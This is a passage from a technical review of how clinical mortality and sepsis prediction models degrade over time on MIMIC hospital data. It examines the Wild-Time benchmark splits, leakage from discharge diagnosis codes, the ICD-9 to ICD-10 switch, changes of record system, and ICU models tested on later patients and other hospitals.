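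The three runs differ only in their random seed, which sets, for example, the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training admissions. The leaderboard in Wild-Time's *A benchmark for in-the-wild distribution shift over time* labels the deviations as corrected sample standard deviations, so three runs that scored 64, 73 and 82 would produce the 9.0 in the table. A 95% interval for the average of three such runs extends from 51 to 95, which includes the possibility of no drop.

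A large drop on these data is still well supported. When Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30% of the admissions for training, the mortality AUROC fell from 89.5 to 71.1, almost the same drop. The ten other training methods they tried on this task also all lost more than ten points. But three runs can't justify a figure nearly as precise as "18 points."

The three models performed almost identically on held-out patients from 2008–2013, with a standard deviation of 0.6, but very differently on later patients. A hospital choosing among them based on past patients could not have known which one would still perform well on later ones.

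The readmission runs agree more closely, so the drop of almost twelve points is unlikely to be due to the choice of random seeds. The drop is harder to interpret, though, because accuracy depends on how many patients are readmitted as well as on how good the model is.

### A split chosen for its gap

For each dataset, Yao and colleagues considered every split that put between 40% and 80% of the data in the training years, ran ordinary training on each one, and chose the split with the largest drop from the early scores to the late scores.

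Choosing the split date with the largest drop could exaggerate the problem considerably in a dataset with dozens of years. With only four year groups, just two dates qualify, the end of 2013 and the end of 2016, so the choice can't have added much. If the true drop was the same for both dates and each estimate had the uncertainty of a three-run average, picking the larger estimate would overstate the drop by about three points on average. This assumes the published results came from the same runs.

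Yao and colleagues included a dataset in Wild-Time only if models did substantially worse on later data. They also built a weather dataset, but left it out of the official benchmark because a model trained on earlier months predicted rainfall almost as well (46.1% accuracy) as one trained on all months (47.6%). By the same rule, they would have excluded hospital records on which models stayed accurate for a decade. Wild-Time can therefore show that a hospital model may get much worse within a few years, but not how often that happens, and its average drop is not an estimate of how fast medical models normally decay.

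### The control trained on all four year groups

Outcomes may be harder to predict for later patients, in which case even an up-to-date model would score badly on them. To test this, Yao and colleagues trained a second model on all four year groups and scored it on the same 2014–2019 admissions.

| Task and score | Trained on 2008–2013 | Trained on all years |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, average AUROC | 72.9 | 91.0 |
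| Death in hospital, worst year group | 65.8 | 88.7 |
| Readmission, average accuracy | 61.3% | 57.2% |
| Readmission, worst year group | 59.5% | 54.8% |

In the mortality control, the AUROC for later years returned to its early level once the training data included admissions from those years, so the later deaths were not inherently harder to predict.

The control failed for readmission, because the model with access to later admissions did about four points worse than the model without it. The difference is only slightly larger than the spread between runs, so it does not show that newer data did harm. But if drift had caused the fall from 73.0% to 61.3%, newer data should have recovered a good part of the loss, and it recovered none. The readmission figures therefore contradict Yao and colleagues' conclusion that the control rules out harder test examples for every task in the benchmark.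 Later readmissions may be harder to predict from codes, or the share of patients who return may have changed in a way that lowers accuracy.

The control is also flawed because, as described, its training and test data overlap. Its training data combine the training portions of all four year groups, which include 99,922 admissions from 2014–2019. Its test data are all 124,907 admissions from those years, so 80% of the test admissions were also used in training. A model can score well on those admissions by memorizing their outcomes, without learning anything that helps with new patients.

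Memorisation probably doesn't explain much of the mortality result. If the control used the same 3,000 updates as the main experiment, the model saw each admission fewer than two times on average, which left little opportunity to memorise individual patients. It also scored 91.0, almost the same as the 90.9 for unseen patients in the early years, and a model that had memorised four-fifths of its test set should have scored much higher. Yao and colleagues could easily have run a cleaner test by scoring the model only on the 24,985 held-out admissions from 2014–2019, which the control never used for training. For readmission, the overlap makes the result worse, because accuracy stayed at 57% even though the model had trained on most of the test admissions.

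The control also had 86% more training data than the original model. The extra data can't account for an 18-point recovery, since cutting the training data to 30% of the admissions lowered the mortality model's performance by less than two points.

So the mortality model failed on later patients because their records differed from the earlier ones in some way that a model can learn. The control does not show what differed, since better treatment, different patients and different coding would all produce the same pattern. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they found no good way to separate covariate shift from concept shift. Their plots show that outcome rates also changed between year groups, so there is some label shift.

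### Codes written after the outcome

Leakage from diagnosis codes, which coders assign only at discharge, is a more serious problem for the mortality task than its split. MIMIC-IV stores these codes for the whole admission, without the time of each diagnosis. If a patient arrives with pneumonia, has a cardiac arrest on the fifth day and dies on the sixth, the finished record contains codes for both conditions. A doctor making a prediction on the first day would have known only about the pneumonia, and might not have had a code even for that.

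The Wild-Time mortality model therefore classifies completed records as deaths or survivals. Shortening the codes to three digits may have made this a little harder. In ICD-9, cardiac arrest is 427.5, but 427 also covers common heart rhythm disturbances that most patients survive. That could be one reason the model's 0.909 is lower than the 0.976 that Ramadan and colleagues obtained from codes alone.

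Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference the timing makes in *EHR2Trace*. Their software converts hospital records into a list of events and stores both when each event happened and when the information became available. In one MIMIC-IV record, staff took a blood sample for a vitamin B12 test 40 hours after admission, and the result was ready at 48 hours, so a model making its prediction at 44 hours should not have the result.

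The experiment covers 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients with a hospital stay of at least three days. It uses logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum of its inputs, which here are counts of the codes in a patient's record up to the time of prediction, including those from earlier stays. The model predicts death by the day after discharge, which occurred in 3.2% of patients. One version was trained only on information available at the time of prediction. Another was trained on records in which every diagnosis from the current stay was backdated to admission, an easy mistake when diagnoses have no recorded times.

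| Training records | Test records | AUROC at 6 hours | AUROC at 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available information only | Available information only | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Diagnoses backdated | Diagnoses backdated | 0.965 | 0.963 |
| Diagnoses backdated | Available information only | 0.642 | 0.694 |

The second row is the closest to Wild-Time, which trains and tests the model on codes from the whole stay. Its AUROC six hours after admission is high because those codes include diagnoses made later in the stay. The third row shows what would happen if a hospital used that model at the bedside. The AUROC falls to 0.642, well below the 0.829 of the model that never had the extra diagnoses, because the model learned to rely on codes that are not yet available. Yang and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged patients die and would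 be about 0.03 for guessing. At six hours it was 0.654 for the model trained and tested on backdated records, 0.222 for the model trained and tested only on available information, and 0.071 for the backdated model at the bedside.

Almost all of the inflation came from the diagnoses. A model trained on records filtered only by when events happened, ignoring the delay before results came back, had an AUROC within 0.012 of the properly filtered model's on realistic test records.

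Even the more realistic score of 0.829 does not quite measure how well the model would perform at the bedside. The experiment leaves out patients who died or went home before three days, and nobody can identify those patients six hours after admission. The same restriction applies to all three rows, so it does not affect the comparison between them.

Yang and colleagues assigned patients to training and test sets at random, without regard to date, so drift doesn't affect their results. Removing the late diagnoses lowered their model's AUROC by 0.32, compared with a drop of 0.18 over time for the Wild-Time model. The comparison is rough because the models and patients differ, but it suggests that a hospital that deployed such a model would have a serious problem on the first day, before any drift.

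It also limits what we can infer about bedside models from the Wild-Time drop. A model that depends on how coders describe a death can fail when coding changes, even if patients and treatments stay the same. A model that uses early blood tests and vital signs would face different changes and could lose more than 18 points or much less.

### What happened to the ICD-10 records

Yao and colleagues describe the input as ICD-9 codes throughout, and they built the model's vocabulary (the list of codes it can recognise) from ICD-9. But if admissions were spread evenly within each year group, about two-thirds of the 2014–2019 test admissions came after the October 2015 switch to ICD-10.

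MIMIC-IV's diagnosis and procedure tables both contain ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes, according to PyHealth's documentation. *Mimic-IV-ICD* (2023), a benchmark for software that assigns codes to patient documents, has 209,359 MIMIC-IV documents with ICD-9 codes and 122,317 (37%) with ICD-10 codes.

Yao and colleagues almost certainly kept the ICD-10 admissions, since the 2017–2019 year group has 57,490 admissions and would otherwise be almost empty. It is unclear from the paper and the repository's instructions whether they translated the newer codes into ICD-9 or passed them to the model unchanged. The four files that users have to download do not include a conversion table, but the code might get one from somewhere else. The sample test record in the paper has ICD-9 codes, such as 155 for liver cancer, but it could come from 2014 or the first nine months of 2015. Finding out would require checking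 the script that prepares the data.

The control doesn't settle the question either, because a model trained on all four year groups would have learned the newer codes in whatever form Yao and colleagues supplied them, and its AUROC would have recovered either way. If they dated admissions correctly, ending the training data in 2013 put every ICD-10 record in the test set, so the switch to ICD-10 may account for part of the drop in mortality prediction performance.

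## Changes in how the hospital records care

A hospital can change how it records care while its patients and their treatment stay the same. A risk model uses only the record, so a new way of describing the same patient affects it just as a new kind of patient would. The largest such change in MIMIC-IV came on 1 October 2015, when American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes.

### One patient coded both ways

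CMS's *ICD 10 Implementation and GEM Overview Presentation* lists 14,025 diagnosis codes in ICD-9 and 68,069 in ICD-10, as of 2009. The number of hospital procedure codes rose from 3,824 to 72,589. ICD-10 also puts some chapters in a different order and groups some conditions differently, according to CDC's *International Classification of Diseases, (ICD-10-CM/PCS) Transition*. The government postponed the switch several times but allowed no transition period because Medicare and many private insurers could not process both kinds of code for the same dates of service, according to CMS's *Transitioning to ICD-10* (2015). Hospitals therefore had little reason to code any stay twice.

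The example below is a patient with septic shock, a severe infection with dangerously low blood pressure, who spends more than four days on a ventilator. The sepsis codes come from CMS's *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2015), and the ventilator codes from datalabs.health's *9672 (Procedure) ICD-9 Code* and CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v34.0 Definitions Manual*.

| | ICD-9 | ICD-10 |
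|---|---|---|
| Septic shock | 995.92 (severe sepsis) and 785.52 (septic shock) | R65.21 (severe sepsis with septic shock) |
| Ventilator for more than 96 hours | 96.72 | 5A1955Z |

A model trained on records from 2008–2013 has inputs only for the codes in the left-hand column. Unless someone translates the new codes, the software either drops them, just as it would drop the code for a new heart-valve procedure, or replaces them all with the same "unknown" symbol.

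Suppose a model starts from a 2% risk of death, then multiplies the odds by 4 for severe sepsis, by 3 for septic shock and by 4 for long ventilation. It gives a patient with all three a 49% risk in September 2015, but gives an identical patient a 2% risk in October.

Some codes cause an error that is harder to notice, because the same characters have different meanings in ICD-9 and ICD-10. MIMIC-IV stores codes without the dot and keeps the ICD version in a separate column. E878 marks a complication of earlier surgery in ICD-9, but in ICD-10 it is E87.8, a disturbance of the body's salts. A program that ignores the version column will count patients with abnormal salt levels as surgical patients, and no code will appear to be missing.

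### What translation can and cannot recover

CMS published the General Equivalence Mappings, files that link each ICD-9 or ICD-10 code to its possible counterparts in the other version. Some pairs match exactly, such as 003.21 in ICD-9 and A02.21 in ICD-10, which both mean Salmonella meningitis. But CMS warns that most links are approximate and that the files are not a one-to-one conversion table.

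Translating the codes for septic shock can go wrong because R65.21 corresponds to both of the old codes together, and the file lists them on separate rows. A program that keeps only the first row will record severe sepsis but lose the shock, and the invented model's predicted risk for our patient falls from 49% to 25%. The change to ICD-10 can also shorten the list of procedure codes. In an example from CMS's *Procedure Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2017), widening two coronary arteries and placing a stent in each takes four ICD-9 codes but only one ICD-10 code. A model that has learned to associate long lists of codes with severe illness would rate the patient coded in ICD-10 as healthier.

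*Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* translates MIMIC-IV diagnoses in the other direction, from old codes to new, as does a heart-failure study, *A Transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality in heart failure* (2025). This creates a different problem, because an ICD-9 code may lack the detail needed to choose between ICD-10 codes. For example, ICD-9 has one code, 599.72, for blood in the urine that is visible only under a microscope, while ICD-10 has R31.1 for the benign form and R31.2 for the rest. If a program always chooses R31.1, then R31.2 is missing from every record before October 2015 and appears suddenly afterwards, as if the hospital had started to see a new disease.

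Researchers can also give up the detail and put codes into broad groups that exist in both versions.

### Twelve years, twelve models

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) took this coarser route in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*. They used 239,246 adult admissions to Beth Israel from 2008 to 2019, of which 6,970 (2.9%) ended in death. They sorted ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes into chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, and merged the corresponding chapters of the two versions. The models' 61 features were a yes-or-no input for each chapter and patient characteristics such as age, sex and ethnic group. The codes describe the finished stay, so the models have the same leakage as Wild-Time's mortality model.

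They first asked whether the records from different years resemble each other, which did not require a model of mortality. They compressed the 61 features into three numbers per admission and estimated the distribution of those numbers for each year. They then measured the distance between the distributions for each of the 66 pairs of years. From these distances they drew a map with one point per year, placing the points so that the distances between them match the distances between distributions as closely as possible. Gradual change appears on the map as a trail of evenly spaced points, with a gap wherever the records changed abruptly.

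A map that compressed the features to three numbers showed two separate groups of years, 2008–2013 and 2015–2019, with 2014 in between. Those three numbers capture only 15% of the variation in the features, but a second compression method produced the same two groups. The death rate stayed about the same throughout, so there was no label shift.

The largest changes in chapter frequency probably came from the switch in coding. Circulatory and endocrine diagnoses, two very common chapters, and cardiovascular procedures became less frequent after the switch. Chapters for symptoms, imaging and "extracorporeal or systemic assistance" grew. Heart disease is unlikely to have become rarer at one hospital just as the codes changed, and Fernández-Narro and colleagues conclude that some codes moved between chapters.

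Our septic patient's diagnoses would have shifted between chapters in this way. In ICD-9, code 995.92 is in the chapter on injury and poisoning and 785.52 is in the chapter on symptoms. The ICD-10 code that replaced them, R65.21, is in the symptoms chapter. Long ventilation was among the miscellaneous procedures in ICD-9, but AAPC's *Respiratory Ventilation, Greater than 96 Consecutive Hours 5A1955Z* lists it in the ICD-10 section "Extracorporeal or Systemic Assistance and Performance". Ventilator patients may therefore account for part of the growth in that section even if their number did not rise.

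Fernández-Narro and colleagues then trained a separate mortality model on each year's admissions and tested it on held-out admissions from each of the twelve years. They did this with random forests and with gradient boosting, both of which combine many decision trees. Scores were best when the training year and the test year were on the same side of the ICD switch. The paper plots the AUROCs but does not state in the text how much they fell when the two years were on opposite sides.

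The block pattern is the most persuasive result in the study. If treatments had changed a little every year, a model trained on 2010 data should do slightly worse on 2011 data and worse again each year after that. One abrupt change explains the two blocks better. Models trained on late years also did worse on early ones, so the pattern isn't just a result of later patients being harder to predict.

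### How much the clusters prove

Fernández-Narro and colleagues grouped the years into two clusters by the data, then again by the models' scores, and tested whether the two groupings agreed. For the random forest's recall, the share of deaths it flagged, the groupings differed only on 2014.

| | Early cluster by score | Late cluster by score |
|---|---|---|
| Early cluster by data | 2008–2013 (6 years) | 2014 (1 year) |
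| Late cluster by data | none | 2015–2019 (5 years) |

They used Fisher's exact test, which calculates the share of possible ways to divide the years that would show agreement or disagreement at least this strong. Of the 924 ways to choose six years out of twelve, 14 do, so the p-value is 14/924, or about 0.015. Nearly all of their other p-values were between 0.02 and 0.03.

Those numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The test assumes that any six years are as likely as any other six to form a cluster, but neighbouring years usually resemble each other. Suppose the data and the scores each had a single break, placed independently and at random. There are eleven gaps between twelve years, so the two breaks would fall in the same gap or in neighbouring ones 31 times out of 121, or about a quarter of the time. The other tests add little evidence, since they use the same twelve years and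 the same models. For their second clustering method, Fernández-Narro and colleagues also placed the starting centres on the first and last years, which favours a split into early and late.

The dates are also uncertain. The study uses the method of Yao and colleagues to give each admission a single year, which Fernández-Narro and colleagues describe as accurate to within one year. In their example, though, admissions from 2015 or 2016 may be labelled 2014, which would happen if the label were the first year of the admission's three-year window. If so, and if admissions were spread evenly, about 92% of those labelled 2013 would have ICD-9 codes, compared with 58% for 2014, 25% for 2015 and none for 2016. This would explain why the map breaks around 2014 although the switch from ICD-9 came in October 2015, and it makes the coding explanation more likely.

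Fernández-Narro and colleagues acknowledge that the approximate years may have made the break look sharper than it was. They repeated the analysis with the original three-year groups and reached the same conclusions, but there are only four groups, and the switch falls within one of them.

None of this rules out a treatment or an admissions policy that changed at about the same time, because the study has no group of patients whose coding stayed the same while their care changed, or the reverse. The concept shift it reports may also be partly a change in coding. Suppose 1,000 patients have a code in the assistance chapter and 100 of them die. If the hospital then starts coding 500 ventilator patients in that chapter, and 150 of them die, the chapter's death rate rises from 10% to about 17%. This meets the definition of concept shift because the risk for patients with a code in that chapter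 has changed, even though no patient became more likely to die.

### The 2008 change of record system

An older study, *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019), comes closer to separating changes in recording from changes in care. It used MIMIC-IV's predecessor, MIMIC-III, which covers 2001 to 2012. Under a special agreement, the researchers had the true year of each patient's care. In 2008 the intensive-care units at Beth Israel replaced their record system, CareVue, with MetaVision, and every bedside measurement got a new item number. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045.

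Nestor and colleagues used 21,877 first intensive-care stays that lasted at least 36 hours. Their models used demographics and 181 laboratory results and vital signs from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. Each year from 2003 on, they retrained the models on all earlier years and tested them on the next one, so the models were never more than a year out of date.

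The measurements were supplied in several forms. The raw form kept every item number separate. The clinical form merged the 181 items into 68 groups based on medical knowledge. For example, all heart rate items formed one group, and glucose measured from a finger prick, serum or whole blood formed another. The table gives the largest drop in AUROC from the first test year to any later year.

| Model | Raw items | Clinical groups |
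|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Both columns cover the same patients, treatments and deaths, and differ only in the form of the inputs. Grouping removed between 41% (LSTM) and 92% (logistic regression) of the loss, so at least that much of it probably came from changes in how care was recorded. These shares are rough because the worst year may differ between the columns, and because grouping also fills gaps in the data, which helps a model even when the record system stays the same.

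Yearly retraining on raw items did not solve the problem quickly. After 2008, most of the accumulated training records still used the old item numbers, and only the GRU-D model began to recover, after about two years. Grouping the items by hand worked better than two automatic methods, statistically compressing all the inputs and matching items by the medical terms in their descriptions.

Nestor and colleagues also showed that ignoring dates can overstate a model's performance. With raw items, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 when patients were split at random, but an average of 0.76 when it was tested over the years in order. With clinical groups, the difference was only 0.017.

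MIMIC-IV does not include the 2008 change of bedside system, because all its intensive-care records come from MetaVision. Models built on measurements instead of ICD codes also avoid the switch between ICD versions, but a future change of bedside system, or a smaller unannounced change in recording, could still affect them. In 2004, for instance, staff suddenly began to record one of the blood-pressure items much more often.

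### Harmonised names, different habits

Merging the item numbers does not always restore a model's performance. In *Deep Kernel Learning for Mortality Prediction in the Face of Temporal Shift*, Rios and Abu-Hanna (2021) studied the same 2008 change using 17 vital signs and other measurements that other researchers had already matched across the two systems. They trained a neural network on 9,646 CareVue stays to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. Its AUROC was 0.857 on held-out CareVue stays and 0.739 on 7,689 MetaVision stays. A network trained and tested on a mixture of both periods reached 0.851, so the later patients were not unusually hard to predict.

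The loss of 0.12 is close to the 0.13 that Nestor and colleagues found for their LSTM with clinical groups, and Rios and Abu-Hanna used a network of the same family. Simpler models lost less in Nestor and colleagues' study. One possible reason for the network's loss is that the inputs also marked each hour in which a measurement was missing and the software had filled in an earlier value. A new system can change how often nurses enter a value, and a flexible model that relies on the pattern of missing values would then fail even though each measurement has the right name. Real changes in care between 2001 and 2012 could also explain the loss, and this experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

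The network's calibration was also worse for MetaVision patients. Rios and Abu-Hanna fitted a line between the model's log-odds and the actual outcomes, which would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 if the model were perfectly calibrated. The intercept was 1.97 and the slope was 0.54, so the network predicted far too few deaths overall and exaggerated the differences in risk between patients.

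### Separating the record from the patient

Most of the sudden change around 2015 in features built from diagnosis and procedure codes could be a change in recording. This is plausible because the record system accounted for roughly 40% to 90% of the lost AUROC in the 2008 results. Neither Fernández-Narro and colleagues nor Wild-Time reports a comparable figure for ICD-10, because neither tested a model on the same patients coded in two ways.

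The cleanest experiment would have professional coders take a sample of stays from after October 2015 and code them again in ICD-9 from the original notes. A model trained on ICD-9 records would then predict deaths for the same patients twice, once from the ICD-10 codes translated to ICD-9 by software and once from the coders' ICD-9 codes. Any difference in the model's performance would come from how the stays were coded. If the model still did worse on the hand-coded stays than on patients from its training years, the cause would have to be the patients, their care or some other change in the notes. The sample would have to be large, since at a death rate of 2.9% a thousand stays include only about 29 deaths.

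Software could do the recoding more cheaply. Researchers could train a coding program on discharge documents from before the switch to ICD-10 and use it to assign ICD-9 codes to the later ones. They would also have to run it on the early test patients so that its mistakes affect both periods equally.

A rougher test needs only the public MIMIC-IV data, because the code version narrows down the dates. A stay with a three-year window of 2013–2015 and ICD-10 codes must have ended on or after 1 October 2015, so it falls in roughly the last three months of that year. A stay with a window of 2015–2017 and ICD-9 codes must come from the first nine months of 2015. The two sets should have similar patients and treatments but use different coding systems. Both sets would be small, and most of the patients would probably be returning ones. The later set would also fall in autumn and winter, when coders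 were still learning the new system. Still, if a mortality model trained on 2008–2013 lost most of Wild-Time's 18 points between the earlier set and the later one, new treatments could explain very little of that drop.

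## Intensive-care mortality models tested on later patients

Several teams have trained mortality models on the vital signs and blood tests of early intensive-care patients at Beth Israel and tested them on later patients. The 2015 switch in codes did not change these measurements. The models ranked later patients by risk of death about as well as earlier ones. Two of the teams also built models for sepsis and long stays, and those performed worse on later patients.

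### Four predictions at the fourth hour

Guo and colleagues made every prediction four hours after a patient arrived in intensive care. They predicted death in hospital within seven days, a stay of more than three further days, the start of mechanical ventilation within 24 hours and the onset of sepsis within seven days. For the last two, they left out patients who were already on a ventilator or had sepsis. The inputs were patient characteristics, bedside measurements from the first four hours, laboratory results and prescriptions from those hours and earlier, and diagnosis and procedure codes from before the patient entered intensive care.

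They trained 20 neural networks on patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on held-out patients from every year group. To check whether later patients were simply harder to predict, they trained new networks on each later group and tested them on the same held-out patients. This is a cleaner control than Wild-Time's, because no test patient was used in training.

Drift was larger when predicting sepsis and long stays than when predicting death and ventilation. The largest loss was 0.090 AUROC, for sepsis in 2017–2019. To illustrate the practical effect, Guo and colleagues imagined 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, and staff who act on any predicted risk above 10%.

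| Model and patients | Missed, of 11 with sepsis | False alarms, of 89 without | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2008–2010, patients from 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 | 22% |
| Trained on 2008–2010, patients from 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 | 16% |
| Trained on 2017–2019, patients from 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 | 23% |

The old model misses one more septic patient and raises seven more false alarms, so staff would answer 38 alarms to find six septic patients, where they used to answer 32 to find seven.

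Guo and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.080 to 0.101 for the drop in sepsis AUROC, which looks too narrow. The 2017–2019 test set had only about 114 patients who developed sepsis, and an AUROC measured on so few is uncertain by roughly 0.05 either way. The interval probably covers only the variation among the 20 networks, not the variation from which patients happened to be in the test set. The mortality task had only about 109 deaths in the same test set, so a drop of 0.02 or 0.03 there could go undetected.

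### Vital signs and blood tests from 2008 to 2022

The study by Uddin and colleagues includes many more deaths, 782 in 2017–2019 and 720 in 2020–2022. They trained models on 14,172 intensive-care stays from 2008–2016 and tested them on 3,038 held-out stays from those years, then on 6,142 stays from 2017–2019 and 4,753 from 2020–2022. The models estimate the patient's risk of dying before leaving hospital, 48 hours into the stay. Their inputs are age, sex, 15 vital signs and other bedside measurements, and 27 laboratory tests. For each measured variable, the models use the last value, mean, spread, minimum, maximum and number of measurements.

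Their main model is a graph neural network. It represents each stay as a central point linked to a point for each variable that staff measured. Each measurement has its own link, which records its time and value. For comparison, they trained gradient boosting and logistic regression on the same patients and computed SAPS-II and SOFA, two standard scores that add up points for abnormal findings in the first 24 hours. The last column of the table shows the models' results in other American hospitals.

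| Model (AUROC) | 2008–2016, held-out | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.878 | 0.900 | 0.896 | 0.809 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.890 | 0.909 | 0.903 | 0.819 |
| Logistic regression | 0.870 | 0.888 | 0.887 | 0.729 |
| SAPS-II | 0.722 | 0.743 | 0.750 | – |
| SOFA | 0.653 | 0.729 | 0.737 | – |

Every model did slightly better on later patients, but so did the two severity scores, whose points never change. The later patients must therefore have been easier to rank, or staff recorded their condition more completely. A model could lose some accuracy over these years without its AUROC falling. Between the held-out patients and those from 2020–2022, AUROC rose by 0.028 for SAPS-II and 0.013 for gradient boosting, so gradient boosting may have lost a little accuracy, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Uddin and colleagues did not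 train a new model on the later patients, which would have shown whether the older models had lost accuracy.

The calibration results are more informative. Training on balanced batches had made the raw risks far too high, so Uddin and colleagues corrected them with Platt scaling, which replaces each risk *p* with a corrected risk *q*:

log-odds(*q*) = *a* + *b* × log-odds(*p*)

They estimated *a* and *b* on patients from 2008–2016 and left them unchanged for the later groups. They sorted the patients in each period into ten equal groups by predicted risk and compared each group's average prediction with its death rate. The average gap was 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points in every period, compared with 17–19 points before the correction. A line fitted to the corrected predictions had an intercept within 0.05 of 0 and a slope between 0.90 and 0.98; the ideal values are 0 and 1.

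The graph network's calibration intercept stayed close to zero even though the death rate rose from 13.1% in the training data to 15.1% in 2020–2022. A model that predicted 13.1% for everyone would have had an intercept of 0.17, so the graph network's predictions must have reflected most of the added risk through the patients' measurements, as expected under covariate shift. The result is an average over three years that include the start of the pandemic and the introduction of dexamethasone, and Uddin and colleagues did not know which patients had COVID-19. Predicted risks that were too low in early 2020 and too high afterwards could have cancelled out.

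### Older training data and other tests

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, left a wider gap between training and testing. The training data were 7,762 stays from the last years of MIMIC-III, 2008 to 2012, and the test data were 21,682 MIMIC-IV stays that cannot have begun before 2013. Pike also predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. A model that used mainly the latest value of each measurement had an AUROC of 0.849. Adding trends and variability raised it to 0.870, and adding how often and when staff took the measurements raised it to 0.876.

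Before any recalibration, Pike's predicted risks were too close together, with calibration slopes between 1.18 and 1.28. For the model with trends, the slope was 1.28 and the intercept 0.54. If both describe one fitted line, a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to a real risk of about 63%, and a predicted risk of 2% to about 1.2%. The cause may be the training rather than drift, because the same models also had slopes above 1 in other American hospitals.

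The previous section gave reasons to distrust models that rely on recording habits, such as the timing of measurements. In Pike's results, measurement timing helped prediction for later patients at Beth Israel but gave no clear benefit in other hospitals. Recording habits at Beth Israel seem to have changed less in a decade than such habits differ between hospitals.

In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) simulated a hospital that trains a model in a given year and never updates it. They did this for each possible starting year and tested each model on all the years that followed. Their MIMIC-IV data had 53,050 patients, of whom 3,334 died in intensive care. AUROC stayed roughly level on MIMIC-IV, but on their American cancer data it jumped and fell as registries added and dropped fields.

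Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat performance over time but tested neither. The outcome and the patients may have been stable, or MIMIC-IV's three-year date ranges may have smoothed out the changes. Smoothing could blur a sudden drop, but it could hardly hide a steady decline over a decade, because the earliest and latest date ranges do not overlap.

### The same models in other hospitals

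Uddin and colleagues also applied their models, without retraining, to 54,696 stays from 205 American hospitals in the eICU database, which covers 2014 and 2015. The graph network's AUROC fell to 0.809 and logistic regression's to 0.729. These drops were much larger than any model's decline over time at Beth Israel.

Missing measurements may be part of the reason. Staff recorded the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for consciousness, in 99% of stays at Beth Israel and 65% of the eICU stays. Lactate, which rises in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, was available for 68% of the Beth Israel stays and 36% of the eICU stays. An average of five graph networks reached 0.852 for patients with a coma score and 0.775 for those without one. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing score.

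Calibration was also worse in the other hospitals. The graph network's calibration slope there was 0.72 after the correction from Beth Israel, so its high predicted risks were too high and its low ones too low. Gradient boosting had a calibration intercept of −0.40, so the actual odds of death were about two-thirds of the predicted odds. Both models would need recalibration on local patients before use. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risks, 62% to 67% died at Beth Israel and 48% died in the other hospitals.

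On the 48,184 stays that also had a prediction from APACHE IVa, a risk score built for American intensive care, the averaged graph network still ranked patients better, with an AUROC of 0.825 against 0.788. The models did not fail elsewhere, but the results make their stability at Beth Israel less reassuring, since it depended on the hospital continuing to measure the same things. If Beth Israel stopped recording coma scores for a third of its patients, its own model's performance might drop as much as it did elsewhere.

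### A length of stay the model could not have known

The results above come from a corrected model. Uddin and colleagues had given an earlier version the patient's total length of stay in intensive care, along with age and sex. The total length of stay is not yet known at 48 hours, and it helps the model because, among patients still in intensive care after two days, those who stay longer die more often.

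They found the leak in an audit and removed it. On the random split from the earlier study, the AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.834 for one design and from 0.840 to 0.820 for another. They changed how they scaled age and sex at the same time, so the drop of about 0.02 is only a rough estimate of the leak's effect. In the EHR2Trace experiment, leakage from backdated diagnoses had a much larger effect, raising the AUROC at 48 hours by 0.10.

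A test on later patients would not have exposed this mistake, because their records also contain the total length of stay. The leak could itself have caused drift, because the median stay rose from 89 hours in the training data to 103 hours in 2020–2022. A model that had learned to associate long stays with death would have predicted higher risks for later patients, even if some of them stayed longer only because no ordinary ward had a free bed.

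The earlier version also compared the graph network with a badly built logistic regression, which had an AUROC of 0.769. Once Uddin and colleagues gave logistic regression the same summary of each variable as the other models, it reached 0.888 and 0.887 in the two later periods, and the graph network's advantage shrank to about 0.01. Gradient boosting, which is much simpler to run, beat the graph network in all three MIMIC-IV periods.

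### Death, long stays and sepsis side by side

*AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022) reports the technical part of an investigation by the health news outlet STAT and researchers at MIT into whether hospital algorithms go out of date. The team trained models on data from 2008–2010 and tested them on each year group, using about 50,000 first intensive-care stays lasting one to ten days.

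The models predicting death in intensive care and stays of three days or more used 8 patient characteristics and 141 bedside measurements from the first 24 hours. The sepsis models predicted onset six hours ahead. Their inputs, which include chronic illnesses, drugs and laboratory results, imitate the published input list of a sepsis model sold by Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. The results are not a test of Epic's product, whose code is not public. The models were logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which reads the hours in order. Each AUROC in the table is an average of three runs.

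| Prediction | Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | Recurrent network | 0.745 | 0.760 | 0.776 | 0.777 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.696 | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.690 |
| Stay of three days or more | Recurrent network | 0.661 | 0.635 | 0.623 | 0.564 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.620 | 0.600 | 0.585 | 0.549 |
| Sepsis, all inputs | Recurrent network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
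| | Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Sepsis, without ICD codes | Recurrent network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
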